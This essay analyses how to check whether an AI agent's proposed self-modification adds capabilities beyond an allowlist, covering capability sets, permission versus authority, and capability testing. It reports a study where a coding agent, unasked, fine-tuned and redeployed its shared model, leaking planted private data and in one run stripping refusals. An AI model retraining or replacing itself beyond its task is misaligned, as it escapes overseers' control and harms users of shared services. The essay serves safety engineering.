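# Checking whether a proposed self-modification expands an agent's capabilities beyond an allowed set

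## What the check has to decide

An AI agent is a model, usually a large language model, together with the software that turns the model's output into action. Some agents can modify themselves by writing new tools, editing their own instructions, or retraining the model they run on. Such a change may give the agent capabilities that nobody approved. To check for this beforehand, a developer has to estimate what the agent could do after the change, subtract what it can already do, and compare the remainder with a list of permitted capabilities. This is difficult because nobody can write down everything an agent can do.

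An agent may arrive at a change of this kind without anyone suggesting it. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, which the AI lab Irregular published in September 2026, describes a test in which two copies of an open-weights model (a model whose parameters users can download and alter) ran in the same system, loaded from the same checkpoint. One copy drove a coding agent. The other drove an application that translated plain requests into a query language Irregular had invented. At the start, the application got 0% of the held-out queries right. Irregular told the coding agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and that it should make the system handle those queries, but did not mention training. The agent had access to the application's code, evaluation tools, training tools, the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the means to put a new model into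 service. It traced the fault to the shared model, fine-tuned that model (trained it further on new examples), and replaced the model behind both the application and future instances of the agent itself.

The repair had other effects. Irregular planted synthetic sensitive details in the training material, and the updated model could later reproduce some of them without access to the source. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* gives the figure as three of six. In another run, the agent's update removed the model's learned refusal to answer certain questions. Both changes reached every service and coding agent that ran on the shared model.

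The test used a staged system in which the weights and training tools were easy to access. Agents proposed fine-tuning more often when they had this access, and less often when the application offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task hinted at it, though they were less reliable at completing the whole update. The test is therefore good evidence that an ordinary repair task can end in a new model, but weak evidence of how often that happens outside a laboratory. Irregular attributes the problem to the combination of training and deployment, which may each be legitimate engineering steps but can together produce lasting changes that nobody separately authorised.

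### What an agent can change in itself

For this check, a self-modification is any change to the agent's model or harness that the agent itself proposes or carries out, whether or not someone asked for an improvement. The harness is everything around the model that turns its output into action. This definition is broader than Irregular's "agentic self-modification", which covers only an agent changing its deployed model without explicit instructions to do so.

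Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write the same division as a pair, (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's parameters and Σ is the harness, which they call the scaffold. They split Σ into instructions, memory, tools and control logic. In practice, it helps to add one entry for swapping the model without training anything and another for starting other agents to work for the agent.

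| Part of the agent | What a change to it might look like |
|---|---|
| Weights | The agent trains its model further on examples that it chose or wrote |
| Choice of model | The agent points its harness at a different model |
| Instructions | The agent rewrites the standing text that the model reads before each task |
| Memory | The agent saves a note for later tasks, or alters which notes it retrieves |
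| Tools | The agent adds a way to send web requests, or gives an existing tool a new option |
| Control code | The agent edits the program that routes messages, schedules steps or enforces limits |
| Sub-agents | The agent sets up a helper with instructions and memory of its own |

A change counts as a self-modification only if it lasts beyond the current task. Ren and colleagues distinguish the agent's configuration from its temporary state, such as an intermediate plan, which the agent discards when the task ends. Revising a plan partway through a task is therefore not a self-modification unless the agent saves the revised plan to a memory that later tasks will read.

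A proposal's label is a poor guide to which row of the table it belongs in. Agents often propose to add a "skill", a routine they can reuse, and Ren and colleagues point out that an agent may store a skill as a tool, an instruction, a memory entry, control logic or trained weights. A new instruction takes effect only as far as the model reads and follows it, whereas an edit to control code takes effect every time. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who present *MOSS*, a system that lets an agent rewrite its own source code, add that text edits cannot reach the decisions that the control code makes for the agent, and that a code edit can do everything a text edit can and more. (They use "harness" for the control code alone.) Of the five self-modifying systems for everyday use that they compared, only MOSS let the agent edit that code.

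Sub-agents complicate the check further because they may bring permissions that their parent lacked. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) warn in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that sub-agents may come with hidden prompts, separate memories and independent credentials.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises that production systems treat all changes to the weights as out of scope. The advice can be hard to enforce. Irregular's agent had a shell, the training tools and a path to deployment, so retraining could happen without anyone deciding it was in scope.

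*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved the rewrite useful. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a coding agent that rewrites its own code around a frozen model and relies on benchmark scores instead of the proofs the Gödel machine required.

### The rule

Both of those systems have a gate, a procedure that accepts or rejects a candidate. The candidate is the agent as it would be after the proposed change. Both gates test for improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps a candidate if it compiles and can still edit a codebase, then scores it on coding tasks. Over 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks in code repositories, rose from 20% to 50%.

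MOSS works on agents that real people are using, so it has to be more cautious. It replays the failed tasks in isolated containers built from the candidate version, and swaps that version in only after the user consents. In one cycle, the mean score on four test tasks rose from 0.25 to 0.61. But the pipeline can reach only four verdicts: the failures are fixed, more work is needed, the model has hit its limit, or the architecture has. None of them concerns what else the new version could do. The user may read the code changes before consenting, so checking for other new capabilities is left to whoever reads them.

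An agent's owner may not want an update even if it improves the agent's score on every task. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) therefore holds that improvement alone cannot justify accepting an update. Its example is a coding agent that may propose new skills but may not modify security tests or expand its own permissions. *ETA* (2026), which covers agents that act in physical environments, builds a similar restriction into its gate. The model may propose an update but cannot rewrite tools, controllers or safety rules, and the runtime rejects any update that breaks a fixed contract, makes safety worse or brings no gain.

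*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) comes closer to this check because it tests each new capability separately. Each must pass a machine-checkable suite of tests, declared in advance, before the code counts as existing. This works when somebody knows which capability is being added, but the check also has to catch capabilities that nobody announced.

Let a be the agent as it stands and a' the candidate. K(a) is the set of capabilities that a has now, and K(a') is the set that a' would have. L is the allowlist, the set of permitted capabilities. The capability difference is

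D = K(a') \ K(a)

which is everything in K(a') that K(a) lacks. The gate accepts a' only if every member of D is in L.

Suppose we number the capabilities, and K(a) = {1, 2, 3}, K(a') = {2, 3, 4, 5} and L = {1, 2, 3, 4}. Then D = {4, 5}. Capability 4 is in L but 5 is not, so the gate rejects the candidate. The candidate has also lost capability 1, but D contains only gains, so checking whether the agent can still do its old job requires a separate test.

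An agent that loses a restriction can do more than before, so the loss should appear in D as a gain. Whether it does depends on what counts as a capability. When Irregular's model stopped refusing certain questions, it may have gained a capability, or it may have been capable of answering all along. The word covers at least what an agent can work out, what its tools let it attempt and what the surrounding system will permit, and one of these can change without the others. For example, *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a design in which an agent can load a new skill without gaining access to any existing file or service, and *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) recommends as a general principle that creating a capability must not confer authority.

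Because the subtraction removes capabilities the present agent already has, the rule keeps agents within the allowlist only if the first agent was within it. Suppose the present agent has capability 9, which is not on the list. A candidate that keeps 9 and adds nothing has an empty D, so the gate accepts it. K(a') can contain nothing beyond K(a) and D together, so if both lie within L, the candidate does too. The same then holds for every later candidate the gate accepts in this way.

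One could also skip the subtraction and compare all of K(a') with L. Subtracting saves work, since an agent can do many things and a single edit usually changes few of them. But if someone wrongly credits the old agent with a capability, that capability drops out of D and nobody examines it. Forgetting something the old agent could do is comparatively harmless, because it only adds one item to look up.

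### Lists and gates

An allowlist excludes every capability that is not on it, whereas a denylist allows everything except the forbidden capabilities it contains. If F is a denylist, the rule is to accept a' only if D and F have no member in common.

If someone had a complete catalogue of capabilities, an allowlist and a denylist would be interchangeable, because removing the forbidden items from the catalogue leaves the permitted ones. The lists differ on capabilities that their author never thought of, which self-modification can easily produce. A denylist would have stopped Irregular's updated model only if somebody had written down in advance that the model must not be able to recite private details from its own weights. An allowlist doesn't require anyone to anticipate the capability, but somebody still has to notice it, because a gate cannot refuse a capability that is missing from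 D.

An allowlist also blocks harmless new capabilities until a person adds them to the list. Developers often reduce this burden by listing tools instead of capabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends limiting an agent to skills built from tools it already has approval to use, on the ground that such an agent cannot exceed its original scope. This restriction guarantees that the agent calls only approved tools, but it is doubtful that the effects of its actions will stay within the original scope unless whoever approved the tools also considered what they can do in combination.

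In standard terminology, a gate is sound if it never accepts a candidate that exceeds the allowlist, and complete if it never rejects a candidate that stays within it. Either property is easy to achieve alone. If 5 of 100 proposals would take the agent outside the list, a gate that rejects all 100 is sound but blocks 95 acceptable changes. A gate that accepts all 100 is complete but lets the 5 through.

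A real gate lands somewhere between, largely because it never has K(a') to work with. It has a projection, an estimate of the candidate's capabilities that somebody makes before putting the candidate to use. If the projection misses a capability that is off the list, the gate may accept a candidate it should have refused, and it is no longer sound. If the projection includes a capability that the candidate does not have, the gate may refuse a good change, and it is no longer complete. (Whether an automatic gate could have both properties for every possible program is a question about proof and computation, and the answer is discouraging.)

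Soundness also doesn't guarantee that L is a sensible list, since a gate can perfectly enforce an unsafe allowlist. A gate keeps its properties only while the agent cannot edit it, which is why *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* calls for controls that the affected components cannot override.

### A coding agent asks for a web tool

For example, a coding agent at a small company reads a private repository, runs its tests and writes files on the local machine. It often has trouble with software libraries that have changed since its model was trained, so it proposes adding a tool to its own harness. The tool sends a request to a given web address and returns the page. Its stated purpose is to read documentation.

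The company's allowlist has four entries: read the repository, run its tests, write local files, and read public documentation. According to the proposal's description, K(a) contains the first three and K(a') contains all four, so D contains only "read public documentation". That entry is on the allowlist, so the gate accepts the proposal.

Every set in that calculation came from a description, though, and each leaves something to settle.

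The check has to decide what the agent will be able to do with the tool. The tool doesn't restrict addresses to documentation pages, so the agent could use it to request other pages. The agent also has a private repository open when it writes a request, so it could include the repository's contents in the request.

The check has to decide whether the proposed tool gives the agent network access it didn't already have. The agent can run tests, which means running code, and it can write files, possibly including the tests. If that code can already reach the network, the tool adds little beyond convenience, but if the machine blocks it, the tool gives the agent network access for the first time. The proposal would read the same in both cases.

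The check has to decide whether the permission to "read public documentation" covers the proposed change. The permission clearly covers the manual on a library's own site. It is less clear whether it covers a stranger's forum post with a snippet of code to paste in, or a page that the agent can fetch only by putting a line of the company's source code into the URL.

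## What counts as a capability

The web tool is hard to judge partly because "can" has several meanings. Saying that the coding agent can publish the company's source code may mean that it knows how, that it has a tool that accepts the command, or that its machine would let the data out. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, call these competence, affordance and authority. Competence is what the agent can infer or plan. Affordance is what the harness lets it express, such as a call to a file tool. Authority is the set of effects the surrounding system will permit. Each effect has a type and a target, such as an update to a particular branch of a repository.

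Competence, affordance and authority can each grow while the other two stay the same. Suppose the coding agent has a shell and a credential that lets it read the company's repository on a server but not write to it. If the company switches to a better model, the agent may start finding security flaws it used to miss, which is a gain in competence alone because its tools and credential are unchanged. If the company instead adds the web tool on a machine whose firewall blocks outgoing traffic, only affordance grows, because the agent can issue web requests but they all fail. If the company replaces the credential with one that allows writing, only authority grows, because the agent could already write the command for pushing changes and run it in its shell, but the server used to reject it.

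A gate should therefore calculate the capability difference D separately for each of the three senses. If it compared only lists of tools, it would flag the web tool, which does nothing yet, and miss the new model and the new credential.

Becoming more competent doesn't give an agent more authority, but it may help the agent use more of the authority it has. Zhang and Zhang would let an agent with a good record use more authority, up to a fixed limit. Performance can't raise that limit, because a record of completed tasks doesn't show that an agent will resist malicious instructions.

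A tool's description may also understate what the tool does. Zhang and Zhang write Req(x) for the effects that an action x requests, and Eff(S, x) for the effects it produces when the agent is in state S. A monitor can rely on requests only if Eff(S, x) ⊆ Req(x), meaning that the action never produces an effect it didn't request. Suppose an agent replaces its local test runner with one that also sends the results to a remote service, and keeps the same command. The request is still "run the tests", so a gate that relies on tool descriptions would find no difference, even though the effects now include sending data out.

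A task's requirements can also change while the agent stays the same. When a coding agent moves from testing a change to pushing it, it needs permission for a more serious effect, even if its model, harness and list of tools are identical. D covers only what the agent has, so it doesn't reflect the new requirement.

### Permission and authority

An agent can also cause effects through others. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, uses "permission" for what a program may do to the things it can access directly. He uses "authority" for all the effects it can cause, including those it causes through other programs. (His subject is object-capability security, where a "capability" is something much narrower: an unforgeable reference that gives its holder access to an object.)

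His example has two programs, Alice and Bob, and the file /etc/passwd, which lists the accounts on a Unix machine. Alice has permission to write to the file. Bob has no such permission but may send messages to Alice. If Alice writes whatever text Bob sends, then Bob has authority to write to the file. If somebody rewrites Alice to ignore Bob, Bob loses that authority, although no permissions have changed. A coding agent could easily be in Bob's position. It may lack permission to deploy software but be able to write to a branch that a build server deploys automatically.

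This matters for a gate because permissions are much easier to look up than authority. Miller compares several ways of estimating what Bob can reach. Reading the current permissions is trivial but unsafe, since it misses the route through Alice. The gate needs to know Bob's eventual authority, but that depends on how every program along the way will behave, and Miller considers it intractable to calculate. Two other methods give safe overestimates. The first looks only at which programs can reach which others, and assumes that each might pass on anything it can. The second also accounts for how some of the programs behave, so its estimate is smaller.

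For example, suppose an agent has current permissions {1} and eventual authority {1, 2}, where each number stands for an effect. The estimate that considers behaviour gives {1, 2, 3}, and the estimate from connections alone gives {1, 2, 3, 4}. If the allowlist is {1, 3}, a gate that checks only current permissions will wrongly accept the agent, because the agent can bring about effect 2. If the allowlist is {1, 2, 3}, the agent is acceptable, but a gate that uses the estimate from connections alone will reject it because of effect 4. A gate that uses the estimate that considers behaviour will accept it.

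Miller prefers the estimate that considers behaviour because it is the smallest one that is both safe and tractable. However, it requires programs whose behaviour someone can predict. If Alice is a language model that reads free text from Bob, a developer has little basis for assuming that Alice will never pass something on, so a cautious developer has to use the estimate based on connections instead.

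What counts as a permission also depends on the level at which one describes the system. A database program may have the operating system's permission to read a whole file, yet show each user only some of the rows. Users will think of the row limits as permissions, but at the level of the operating system they are part of how one program behaves. A user can do the same things to the rows under either description. So a developer can't get a list of effects by combining the permissions from the harness, the operating system and the cloud provider.

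Miller defined permission and authority informally. In *Permission and Authority Revisited*, Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016) later proposed formal definitions of both terms, and of the bounds, for a small object-oriented language. Miller's analysis leaves out covert channels, such as one program signalling to another by varying its response time, so even his safe estimates miss effects sent through those channels.

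### What a model can do if it tries

Competence is harder to determine than authority because no system keeps a record of it. One attempt at a task is not enough to show whether a model can do it, since the model might succeed by luck or fail because of a poor prompt.

Philosophers have often said that a person can do something if they would do it when they tried. This definition can be adapted to models. A model can do X if, under some set of conditions (a prompt, a sampling method, a set of tools), it reliably succeeds at tasks of type X when it tries.

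A model is trying to do X, in the minimal sense used here, if aiming at X explains its output better than the alternatives do. An evaluator can test this by changing the input. Suppose a model answers that the bug in a file is on line 40. If it is trying to find the bug, its answer should change when the bug is moved to line 52, but not when an unrelated variable is renamed. A model that answers "40" every time may just be repeating a comment in the file.

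To measure competence, an evaluator discards the outputs that were not attempts and calculates the success rate on the rest. Suppose a model receives 100 requests, refuses 80, attempts 20 and succeeds at 18. It succeeds on 18% of the requests but 90% of the attempts, and the conditional analysis goes by the 90%. (The 90% might not hold for the other requests, since the model may have attempted only the easy ones.)

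Because the analysis requires success under only one set of conditions, competence is much easier to demonstrate than to rule out. One prompt that reliably works is enough to demonstrate it, but a hundred failed prompts don't rule it out, because an untried prompt might still work.

Some people object that models don't try to do anything. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) avoids the issue by defining capability as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol, without inferring intent. This is a sensible way to report a test, but it ties capability to the protocol, and a gate must account for what the agent can do outside the test. The conditional analysis also applies outside the test, and its notion of trying requires only predictions about how the output will vary with the input.

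A more serious worry is that "some set of conditions" is too broad, since some prompt always contains the answer. But a model with such a prompt is copying, which an evaluator can show by changing the problem and leaving the old answer in the prompt. Partial help is harder to classify. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which tests models that handle both images and text, measures performance on each task with no help ("natural capability"), with the earlier steps supplied correctly ("intrinsic capability"), and with those steps supplied incorrectly ("resilience capability"). A model might answer questions about a chart correctly 40% of the time unaided and 85% of the time when given the chart's values. An agent that can write its own instructions and tools may be able to supply that help itself, so a gate for self-modification should usually use the higher figure.

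It can also be unclear how a model got its answer, because nobody knows exactly how much one has to reword a problem before it stops resembling something in the training data. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes two ways to define a capability. Under the first, a model has a capability if it reliably behaves in the right way over a stated set of inputs. Under the second, it has the capability if some circuit inside it can do the computation, even if that circuit is inactive at the time. The second definition is attractive for a gate because it would count abilities that no prompt has brought out yet, but applying it requires finding the circuit.

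I'm not sure the distinction between working out an answer and remembering it always matters for a gate. A memorised attack on a piece of software works just as well as one the model invented. The distinction does matter for predicting how the model will do on software it has never seen.

### Rates, attempts and tools

The word "reliably" needs a threshold. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) requires average performance over many queries and prompts to be significantly above a baseline, and to stay there when the wording changes slightly. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds on a model's chance of solving a task within a computing budget. The task counts as impossible for the model if that chance is below a number close to zero, and as feasible if it is above a chosen higher level. The model solves tasks between the two thresholds erratically.

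An overall pass rate can hide whether a model has lost the ability to do some tasks or has become less reliable at them. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives an example with ten tasks and four attempts at each. The floor is the share of tasks that a model solves on every attempt, and the ceiling is the share that it solves at least once. A model that always solves nine of the tasks and never solves the tenth has a pass rate, floor and ceiling of 90%. If it now always solves six and never solves the other four, all three figures fall to 60%. If it instead solves each of the nine tasks on some attempts but not on all four, the floor falls to 0 and the ceiling stays at 90%.

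The pass rate could also be 60% in that last case. If the model solves six of the nine tasks three times each and the other three twice each, it succeeds in 24 of 40 attempts. So one agent with a 60% pass rate might be able to solve six of the tasks, while another with the same rate might be able to solve nine.

The number of attempts matters just as much. If an agent has probability p of succeeding on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is

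1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent has a 2% chance of succeeding at a task on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is 18% in ten attempts and 87% in a hundred. The 87% is the relevant figure for an agent guessing at a way into a server, because it will find out when an attempt works. If the agent is writing medical advice and can't tell which of its hundred answers is right, 2% is closer to the truth.

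A usable entry in K(a) therefore has to include a success rate, a budget of attempts and a set of tools. For example, an entry might read "repairs failing tests in Python repositories on at least half of tasks, with five attempts, a shell and no network". Even then, the choice of rate affects D. Suppose the present agent repairs 45% of such tasks and the candidate 55%. With a threshold of 50%, this is a new capability. With a threshold of 40% both agents already have it, and with 60% neither does. Developers should choose the threshold before they see the scores, and choose a low one where a single success could do serious harm. (Whether a gap of ten points is more than noise is a question for statistics.)

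### Speed and reach

In *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, Lu (2026) distinguishes updates that let an agent solve tasks it could not have solved before from updates that only let it do what it already could faster or with fewer resources. He defines an agent's "native reach" as the tasks for which an acceptable solution exists with the agent's default support, and its "closure frontier" as the tasks for which one exists with any support the interface permits.

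Lu demonstrates the difference on small programs of seven logic gates, arranged in a tree that reads eight inputs. Each gate is an AND, an OR or an XOR (which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1), and all seven start as AND. A repair agent changes the gates it may edit until the program matches a hidden target. It can produce 3⁴ = 81 programs if it may edit only the four gates next to the inputs, and 3⁷ = 2,187 if it may edit all seven.

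He then compared two search methods. The first tries the candidates in order. The second stores each counterexample the checker returns and skips candidates that conflict with it. With all seven gates editable, the first method needed 1,094 checks on average and the second needed 10.42. Both reached all 2,187 targets, so the better search added none, while the wider permission had added 2,106.

Lu also proves that one of those new targets was impossible for any search to find under the old permission. This target outputs 1 if the first four inputs are all 1 or the last four are all 1, so it outputs 1 when the first four are 1 and the last four are 0. Under the old permission, the final gate must stay an AND. On this input, the half of the tree that reads only 0s outputs 0 whichever gates it contains, so the final AND outputs 0 and the program is wrong.

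These were explicit search procedures and used no language model. Lu also cautions that computing time does not fall as much as the number of checks, because the second method still examines candidates itself before submitting one.

On this account, doing an old task faster is not a new capability, provided the agent can search for as long as it likes. The second method never needed more than 35 checks. If 35 were the limit, the first method would find 35 of the 2,187 targets, or 1.6%, while the second would find all of them. Greater speed therefore doesn't change an agent's affordances or authority, but it does add a competence if it brings a task within a limit that the agent actually faces. This needs no special rule, because each competence comes with a budget. "Guesses the password within a year" and "guesses the password within an hour" are separate entries, and an update may add the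 second to an agent that already had the first.

### Lost refusals

Training a model to refuse certain requests seems mainly to change how often it tries to fulfill them. A cleverly worded prompt can often get past a refusal, and a little further training can remove it, which suggests that the model could have answered all along. On the conditional analysis, then, a model that loses its refusals, as Irregular's did, has probably become more willing to answer without becoming more competent.

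A model that attempts 20 of 100 requests and succeeds at 90% of them gives 18 successful answers. A modified version that attempts 95 and succeeds at the same rate gives about 86. Its competence has not increased, so a gate that measures only competence would accept it.

The conditional analysis has a problem when a refusal is so thorough that no prompt can overcome it. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it seems odd to call this an ability. Similarly, someone with a severe phobia might be able to pick up a spider if she tried, but be unable to make herself try. One solution is to require that some action open to the model would lead to success. For a model that only produces text, this means text it has a real chance of producing. A perfect refusal would then remove the ability, and losing the refusal would restore it. In practice nobody can try every prompt,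 so a developer will rarely know whether a refusal is perfect. It's safer to measure willingness separately than to rely on a lost refusal showing up in D as a competence.

Miller's distinction between permission and authority helps explain what has been gained, and by whom. Let Alice be the agent and Bob one of its users. Bob can't change the file as long as Alice refuses to write to it. If Alice stops refusing, Alice's permissions stay the same but Bob's authority grows. So does the authority of anyone else who can get a message to the agent, including whoever wrote a web page that it reads.

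### Knowledge moved into the weights

Suppose an agent answers questions about customers by looking them up in a records service it is permitted to use. It then trains its model on the records so that it can answer from memory. Lu calls this kind of change "internalization", meaning that something that used to need optional support becomes part of what the agent does by default. In his logic-gate example, the agent could edit one gate by default and four with the optional support that the old interface permitted. Making four the default raises native reach (what the agent can reach by default) from 3 targets to 81, but the closure frontier (what it can reach with permitted support) stays at 81. By this standard, the agent with the memorised records can't do anything new.

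This seems right as long as the agent stays where it is and keeps its access to the service. But the weights may be moved to places where the service is not available. The service can also check and log each request and later withdraw access, but these controls don't apply to a copy of the records in the weights. If other applications run on the same model, their users may be able to extract records that they have no permission to look up.

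Listing each competence with the tools it uses helps distinguish "recites customer records, using the records service" from "recites customer records, using no tools". Only the second is new, and an evaluator can find it by disconnecting the lookup tools and testing both versions of the agent. If the agent never had permission to look up the records, storing them adds something new by Lu's standard too.

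### A gate for each sense

Willingness is not a capability, but it has a row in the table below because a change in it can do as much harm.

| Sense | What a developer can list | What a test can measure | Gate that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Tasks that somebody has thought of, each with a success rate, a budget and a set of tools | The success rate on attempts, under the best conditions the evaluator can find | Tests of the present agent and the candidate, which can show that a competence is present but not that it is absent |
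| Affordance | The tools in the harness and their options, though a shell or a general web tool makes the list open-ended | Whether the harness accepts a given call | A direct comparison of the two lists against the allowlist, with extra scrutiny for open-ended tools |
| Authority | Current permissions exactly, and indirect effects as an overestimate | Whether the surrounding system blocks a given effect | Limits that a system outside the agent's control enforces on effects |
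| Willingness | Kinds of request that the agent ought to refuse | How often the agent attempts them | A comparison of refusals before and after the change, alongside the tests of competence |

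## Why capabilities are hard to list

The gate needs K(a) and K(a'), the capabilities of the current agent and the candidate. It is easy to write an entry for one competence, with its success rate, attempt budget and tools, but nobody can write an entry for every competence.

There is no limit to the number of tasks. An agent that can add two numbers can add infinitely many pairs of them, and a user can ask a coding agent to fix any bug in any program, including programs that don't exist yet. The usual solution is to list abilities instead. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* contrasts the "thousands or tens of thousands" of distinct work tasks in a modern economy with a relatively small number of basic capabilities. But grouping tasks into abilities relies on the guess that an agent which succeeds at some tasks in a group will succeed at the rest.

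Whether a model seems to have a capability depends on how broadly the test questions are grouped. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the questions of a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) into a tree. The root covers the whole benchmark, each branch a narrower ability, and each leaf a single question. On a mathematics benchmark, the model GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions on calculating combinations and arrangements, but 49.1% of those on analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry. If having an ability means scoring at least 60%, the model has the first ability and lacks the second. Whether it passes that threshold for mathematics as a whole depends on how many questions of each kind the benchmark contains.

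The level of detail also changes the capability difference D. Suppose K(a) has an entry "finds bugs in code", and an update lets the agent find a kind of security flaw it always missed before. Both versions find bugs, so D is empty. If the entries are individual bugs instead, D may contain thousands of items, most of them trivial, and no allowlist could name them all in advance. Zeng and colleagues argue that any single level of detail risks being too broad to be precise or too specific to be readable. Their method arranges abilities in a tree and reports an ability as weak only if the branches directly below it that have enough questions are also weak. Otherwise it looks further down the tree. A developer could use the same rule for strengths, and enter "algebra" in K(a) only if the agent passes on every branch directly below algebra that has enough questions.

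Abilities also combine. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, divide cognition into ten faculties. Two of them, problem solving and social cognition, are composites of the others, because separate tests of reasoning and memory don't show how well a system uses them together. An agent with 100 separate abilities has 4,950 pairs of them and 161,700 triples. Most combinations probably add nothing surprising, but a tester can't tell which ones do without trying them. (Tools combine as well, and those combinations are easier to calculate.)

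Another problem is that K(a) is supposed to contain competence, while a test records only the successful display of a capability, which *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) calls performance. An ability may be missing from the list only because the tester used a poor prompt or gave up too early. Burnell and colleagues add that a model's score depends on the harness around it, much as a person's score depends on whether they have a calculator. Two careful testers can therefore write different lists for the same agent if they put in different amounts of effort.

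Finally, testers only test for capabilities they have thought of, and few would have thought to check Irregular's query application for memorised private details. Lists based on human abilities are especially likely to have such gaps, since Burnell and colleagues expect AI systems to have cognitive processes that people lack.

### Why authority is easier to list

An agent can affect things outside itself only through other systems, such as a file system, a network connection or an account on a server. A developer can list these connections and what each one allows. For example, suppose the coding agent's credential covers three repositories, and the server offers four operations on each: read, write, delete and change permissions. With that credential, the agent can affect the server in at most 12 ways, whichever model it runs on. The server rejects any other request, even one that nobody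 foresaw.

An agent can work out how to exploit a bug without any other system's cooperation, so developers have no checkpoint where they could count the things it can work out or block the ones that are not on a list.

A single entry in a finite list of effects can cover many others. "Write to this repository" covers every file the agent could write and anything the build server does in response. Miller's analysis showed that a developer usually has to settle for an overestimate of such indirect effects. That overestimate is useful because it can be safe and still rule out some effects. For competence, the only safe overestimate is that the agent can work out anything. A developer can use that assumption to choose limits on authority that would hold even if it were true, but can't calculate D from it, because K(a) and K(a') would be identical.

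### Lists based on human abilities

One way to get a short list of competences is to borrow one from psychology. The OECD has nine indicators, six for abilities such as language, problem solving and creativity, and three for vision, handling objects and robotics. Each has five levels, and the fifth matches all aspects of the human ability. Experts developed the indicators over five years, using their own judgement where no formal tests existed. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes its list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard model of human intelligence, and tests AI systems with versions of the tests psychologists give to people.

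These lists make it possible to compare AI with people, but they are too coarse for a gate. Each ability has only five levels, so an agent could learn to break into a type of server it could not break into before and stay at the same level of problem solving. The OECD's ratings also describe the best performance in the field as of November 2024, so a particular system may lack some of the rated abilities. Burnell and colleagues propose profiles of individual systems, which compare each system's scores with those of a sample of adults. However, they say good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and they present their ten faculties as a starting point, not a complete account.

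### Automated Capability Discovery

Another approach is to have a language model think up the tests. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, published in February 2025, use one model as a "scientist" that proposes tasks and another as a "subject" that attempts them. The same model can play both parts. The process keeps an archive of tasks, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting. Each round has four steps:

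1. The scientist reads an earlier task and summaries of several others, then writes a new kind of task. It has to supply two examples, instructions for the subject and a program that scores the answers. If a program can't score them, as with a short story, the program calls a model to judge them.
2. The scientist sees how the subject does on a trial run, and may revise the task up to five times to correct mistakes or change the difficulty.
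3. A model compares the task with the five most similar ones in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
4. The subject attempts the task five times. The process records a capability if the subject reliably succeeds (the threshold was 60%) and a "failure mode" if it reliably fails.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks that the filter judged new. A clustering program sorted these into 25 groups, including puzzles, code generation and the interpretation of legal texts. The run cost about $450. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues, but failed when asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat". GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models have long surpassed it, so these results are useful mainly as a demonstration of the method. The tasks were also limited to a single exchange of text, so they tested a model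 without the tools that an agent would have.

The archive's 1,330 tasks include ones the subject failed, and only those it succeeded at would count as capabilities and go into K(a). When Lu and colleagues used the much weaker Llama3-8B as the subject, the process found slightly more tasks, 1,395.

To check the results, Lu and colleagues showed the GPT-4o tasks and answers to people, who considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores agreed with the human ones with an F1 of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of automatically passed answers that people also passed with the share of human-passed answers that the automatic scoring also passed. When the two disagreed, the automatic scoring was more often too generous than too strict. Agreement was lowest on the tasks that people rated very difficult.

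Scoring the current agent too high is the more dangerous error for a gate, because it removes tasks from D. These mistakes may be most common on very difficult tasks, where an update is also likely to add new capabilities.

### How complete the list is

After 5,000 rounds, the filter still accepted about 20% of new proposals, so Lu and colleagues conclude that they had probably not found everything GPT-4o could do. The filter may also have been too lenient. *QD-Rec* (2026), which generates recommendations and also uses a model to judge novelty, reports an archive that kept growing even though its diversity changed little after about the first 100 evaluations. This is probably because the new entries differed from their neighbours but lay within the range the archive already covered. A growing count of "new" tasks is therefore weak evidence that a tester is still discovering new abilities.

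The choice of scientist also has a large effect. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 proposed the tasks and GPT-4o remained both the subject and the judge of novelty, the process found 2,873 tasks in 46 clusters. Some were in areas that GPT-4o had not explored as the scientist, such as inventing a language for a species that uses echolocation. Since the subject was the same, the longer list must be due to the scientist. Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientists for this reason. They also found that repeated runs gave a consistent collection of tasks, which they interpret as a stable signature of the subject. The consistency could equally come from the scientist, since a model that never proposes tasks in a certain area will produce lists that consistently omit it.

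The clustering program would not form a cluster from fewer than 16 tasks. If the archive contained only three tasks on evading security software, they could not form their own cluster, and someone reading the list of 25 clusters would not see them. A gate should therefore work from the individual tasks and use clusters only to help people browse the archive.

### Later systems

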